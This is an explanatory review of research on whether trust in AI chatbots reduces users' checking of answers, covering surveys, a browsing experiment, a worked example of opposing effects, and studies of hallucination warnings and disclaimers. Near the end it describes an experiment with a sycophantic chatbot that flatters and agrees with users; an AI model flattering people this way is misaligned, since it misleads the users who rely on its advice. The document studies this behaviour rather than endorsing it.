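When satisfaction is held fixed, the positive links between trust and these practices nearly disappear, and the one for checking turns slightly negative, to about the same value as without the five identical responders. But if trust and these practices each make people more satisfied, holding satisfaction fixed artificially lowers the correlations, so this result doesn't prove a hidden link.

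When asked which outputs they always verify, 68.0% of respondents chose factual content, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Pyae interprets the breadth of these answers as further evidence that checking is routine. But the order fits the usual argument at least as well, because people most often check the kind of output most likely to be false. Asking people what they "always verify" also encourages them to name something, so the percentages may be too high.

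### Critical thinking is broader than checking

In two other surveys, people who had more faith in AI reported less critical thinking. This is not the same as less checking, so the surveys don't necessarily contradict Pyae.

Lee and colleagues asked each respondent for three examples of using AI at work and whether they had thought critically in each case. Respondents said they had in 59% of the 936 usable examples. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50, p < .001).

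Their overall trust in AI, by contrast, made no difference (a coefficient of −0.01, p = .97). This suggests that general trust may be a poor predictor of what people do with a particular answer. But the regression included both overall trust and confidence in AI for the task, and Lee and colleagues point out that this confidence may already capture whatever overall trust would have explained. General trust could still matter by making people more confident in AI for each task.

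The link with confidence could also arise because people are more confident in AI when the task is easy, and easy tasks need less thought. One respondent asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". Fifty-five people described tasks they considered trivial or unimportant. The regression accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for how hard or important it was.

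Distrust alone won't make people check an AI's answer if they don't know how. People who felt more able to evaluate AI's output were more likely to report critical thinking (p = .046). Fifty-eight respondents described obstacles to inspecting answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

In this survey, "critical thinking" included checking answers, but also rewording prompts, judging whether an idea was practical and making an email sound less like AI. Of the 319 respondents, 114 described comparing an answer with other sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking the sources it cited. These groups may overlap, so between 36% and 43% of respondents described at least one of these checks. Some others checked code by running it.

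For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their general habits in coursework, such as whether they reflect on their own understanding, want to know why something works, and question evidence. These habits are even further removed from checking, since none of them requires a chatbot. A student who seldom reflects on lectures could still look up every reference ChatGPT supplies.

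Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely (standardised coefficient 0.64), and those who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need for understanding (−0.21). The researchers conclude that trust affects these habits through use. They theorise that students who repeatedly hand mental work to AI get used to not doing it.

A single survey can't establish that order, as the researchers acknowledge. Students who dislike reflecting may be more likely to take up AI. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The estimate for the indirect link from trust to reflection is −0.39, which falls outside its confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45. The estimates for need for understanding are negative, but their confidence intervals are positive.

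Neither survey therefore refutes Pyae. People may think less about their work when they trust AI and still look up a fact before using it. Checking may also have fallen, but the survey answers don't separate it from the other things the surveys measured.

### What people's browsing showed

Yazan and colleagues recorded checking directly, and their results support the argument that trust replaces it. In their experiment with 199 people, those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages (p < .001). By a rough calculation from the paper's regression, people one standard deviation below average in trust would open such a page for about 75% of the questions, people with average trust for about 57%, and people one standard deviation above average for about 37%.

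Several differences could explain why the link is much clearer here than in Pyae's survey. The browser extension recorded what people did, so the result doesn't depend on their own accounts of what they did. The trust score averaged four items with high internal consistency (alpha = 0.93), and it measured trust in chatbots for finding information, which is much closer to the task than trust in general.

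The timing of the trust questions is a serious problem, though. The paper treats trust as something participants had before the task, but they rated it afterwards, when the chatbot had already given wrong answers to three of the six questions. Anyone who opened other pages could have discovered these errors, so checking may have lowered their trust. One participant explained their distrust by saying that the chatbots "were mostly wrong", which seems to refer to the answers they had just seen.

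People were more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot (p = .007). This would fit with people checking when they suspect an error, but the same doubt applies here, because they rated the difficulty after answering, when they might already have found a contradiction. Whether the chatbot was actually wrong made no significant difference to how often people opened these pages (p = .92), so even if suspicion did lead people to check, it didn't seem to make them check wrong answers more often than correct ones.

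### How opposite effects can cancel

Checking can also raise trust if the answers prove correct, and in a survey this could hide the effect of distrust on checking.

Suppose four students rate their trust in ChatGPT in September. Over the next month, the two doubtful students check eight answers and the two more trusting ones check two. All the checked answers are correct, and each check raises the student's trust by 0.25 points.

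| Student | Trust in September (1–5) | Answers checked | Trust in October (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Cara | 3.0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Dev | 4.0 | 2 | 4.5 |

The correlation between students' trust in September and their checking is −0.83. But if a researcher surveys them in October about their current trust and their checking over the past month, the correlation will be exactly zero. In October, for example, Ana and Cara trust ChatGPT equally, but Ana has checked four times as much. The researcher might well conclude that checking is a habit unrelated to trust, although distrust made Ana and Ben check.

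The opposing effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. They are much more likely to cancel partly, which would leave a weak negative correlation like the −0.12 in Pyae's survey.

In Yazan's experiment, the two effects would have worked in the same direction. Distrustful people would check more, and since half the chatbot's answers were wrong, checking would often lower their trust further. The same behaviour could therefore produce almost no correlation between trust and checking in a survey of everyday users, but a strong negative correlation in this experiment. Researchers could test this by measuring trust before and after people check, and by varying how often the chatbot is right.

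### Whether errors create a habit of checking

News reports often contrast how many students have seen AI make mistakes with how few regularly check its output. A prominent example comes from *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a report by the Policy Institute at King's College London. For the report, the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain between 16 and 29 April 2026, 899 of whom used AI.

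Of these 899 students, 85% said AI-generated work or content they used had at least one of six problems. The six included bland text and the wrong tone, so the figure is not the share who had noticed a hallucination. Factual errors were the most common problem (37%), followed by made-up sources, quotes or statistics (31%). Between 37% and 68% of the students had therefore encountered at least one of these two problems, depending on the overlap.

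The survey also asked how often students "check or verify the output before using it", such as by checking original sources or references. Fifteen percent said always, 28% usually, 37% sometimes, 15% rarely and 4% never. Together, 43% always or usually check, which the Times Higher Education headline *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) rounds up to half.

These percentages show that finding a problem isn't enough to make most people check regularly. Even if all 43 regular checkers had found a problem, they would be only 51% of the 85 students who had. But the percentages can't show whether errors make checking more likely, because students who had never found a problem might check even less.

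In the same research, 65% of the 837 workers who used AI had found problems, a much smaller share than among students. Yet 44% of these workers usually or always checked, almost the same as among students. Workers and students differ in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that finding errors has little effect on checking.

Students who notice an error might not make a habit of checking, partly because most of the problems did little harm. They were a minor inconvenience at most for 55% of students, a moderate problem for 36% and a serious one for 9%. A student who spots a wrong date in time may even feel reassured, since they caught it without looking anything up. They may also conclude only that they shouldn't ask ChatGPT for dates.

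Some people would rather stop using a chatbot than check its answers. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who learned that the chatbot's answer was wrong rated their willingness to use it again at an average of 1.76 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for those who learned that it was right. These participants had seen only one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, so they lost nothing by giving it up.

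People may also fail to draw any general conclusion from an error. In two of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones, yet later followed the unhelpful assistant as readily as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the assistant was unreliable. The experiments measured whether people followed advice, not whether they checked it, but the same uncertainty could easily keep people from forming a habit of checking.

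Yazan's experiment includes a small, incidental test of whether errors lead to checking, because chance decided whether the first answer each person saw was right or wrong. People who saw a wrong answer first were no more likely to open ordinary web pages during the task. They were in fact less likely to, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .08). People also didn't open such pages more often as they worked through the six questions and saw more wrong answers (p = .56). Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so these results show how people behaved after encountering errors, whether or not they knew about them.

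In everyday life, checking may well come before noticing errors, since people who look things up find more mistakes. This alone could explain the German survey's correlation of 0.32 between noticed hallucinations and caution with ChatGPT.

Some people say that seeing errors led them to check chatbots' answers. One of Pyae's respondents had seen chatbots make mistakes in calculus and discrete mathematics, "so I always recheck final results". Others may have seen the same mistakes and not changed their habits, and a survey of people's reasons for checking won't identify them.

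Errors that people notice without checking would provide a better test. When a chatbot's code crashes, careful and careless users both find out. If people check more in the weeks after such a crash than they did before, it can't be because careful people were more likely to discover the error.

### Whether warnings make people more careful

A warning could make people doubt a chatbot before they have noticed an error. Ideally, it would lower their belief in false answers but not in true ones. Suppose people rate the accuracy of true answers at 4.0 out of 5 and false ones at 3.5. A warning that lowers both ratings by half a point makes people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If it lowers only the rating for false answers by half a point, the gap between the two ratings doubles from 0.5 to 1.0.

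*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who saw a warning rated hallucinated content as less accurate and disliked it more, while their ratings of genuine content didn't fall. Perhaps the warning made people read more closely, which would help them notice false statements without making them doubt true ones.

Close reading still misses many hallucinations. Even with the warning, people identified only 57% of major hallucinations and 32% of minor ones. The minor ones are more worrying because a small false detail in an otherwise accurate answer gives readers little reason to look it up.

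More routine notices seem to have less effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on information about finance, health and AI, found that disclaimers on AI content didn't substantially reduce trust. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. On average, people who saw a banner at the top of AI content rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11, while those who saw no disclaimer rated it at 3.12. A disclaimer can't influence people who never saw it, so these self-ratings are a poor measure of its effect, but they don't suggest that the banner had any. The researchers suspect that people have learned to ignore such banners.

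The wording of a warning can also affect what people think of a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people were randomly assigned to see no label or one of three labels above a chat with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A label that simply disclosed the use of AI had no detectable effect on what people thought of the chatbot. The most explicit label, which described sycophancy and its impact, lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers by 0.14 standard deviations, just under the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. The experiment tested flattery rather than false facts, but it suggests that people who think less of a chatbot may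 not rely on it less.

Giving people evidence may help them spot hallucinations more than telling them to be careful. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which 560 people judged the accuracy of a language model's text. One group saw search results alongside the text, one searched for themselves and one had no search results. Both groups with search results rated hallucinated content as less accurate than the group without them did. Those who searched for themselves also rated genuine content as more accurate and felt more confident in their judgements.

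Checking can thus raise belief in true answers and lower belief in false ones, which a warning alone can hardly do. But the researchers decided who would search, so the experiment doesn't show what would lead people to check on their own. The experiment on hallucination warnings doesn't show this either, because people who rate a false answer as less accurate may still not look it up.
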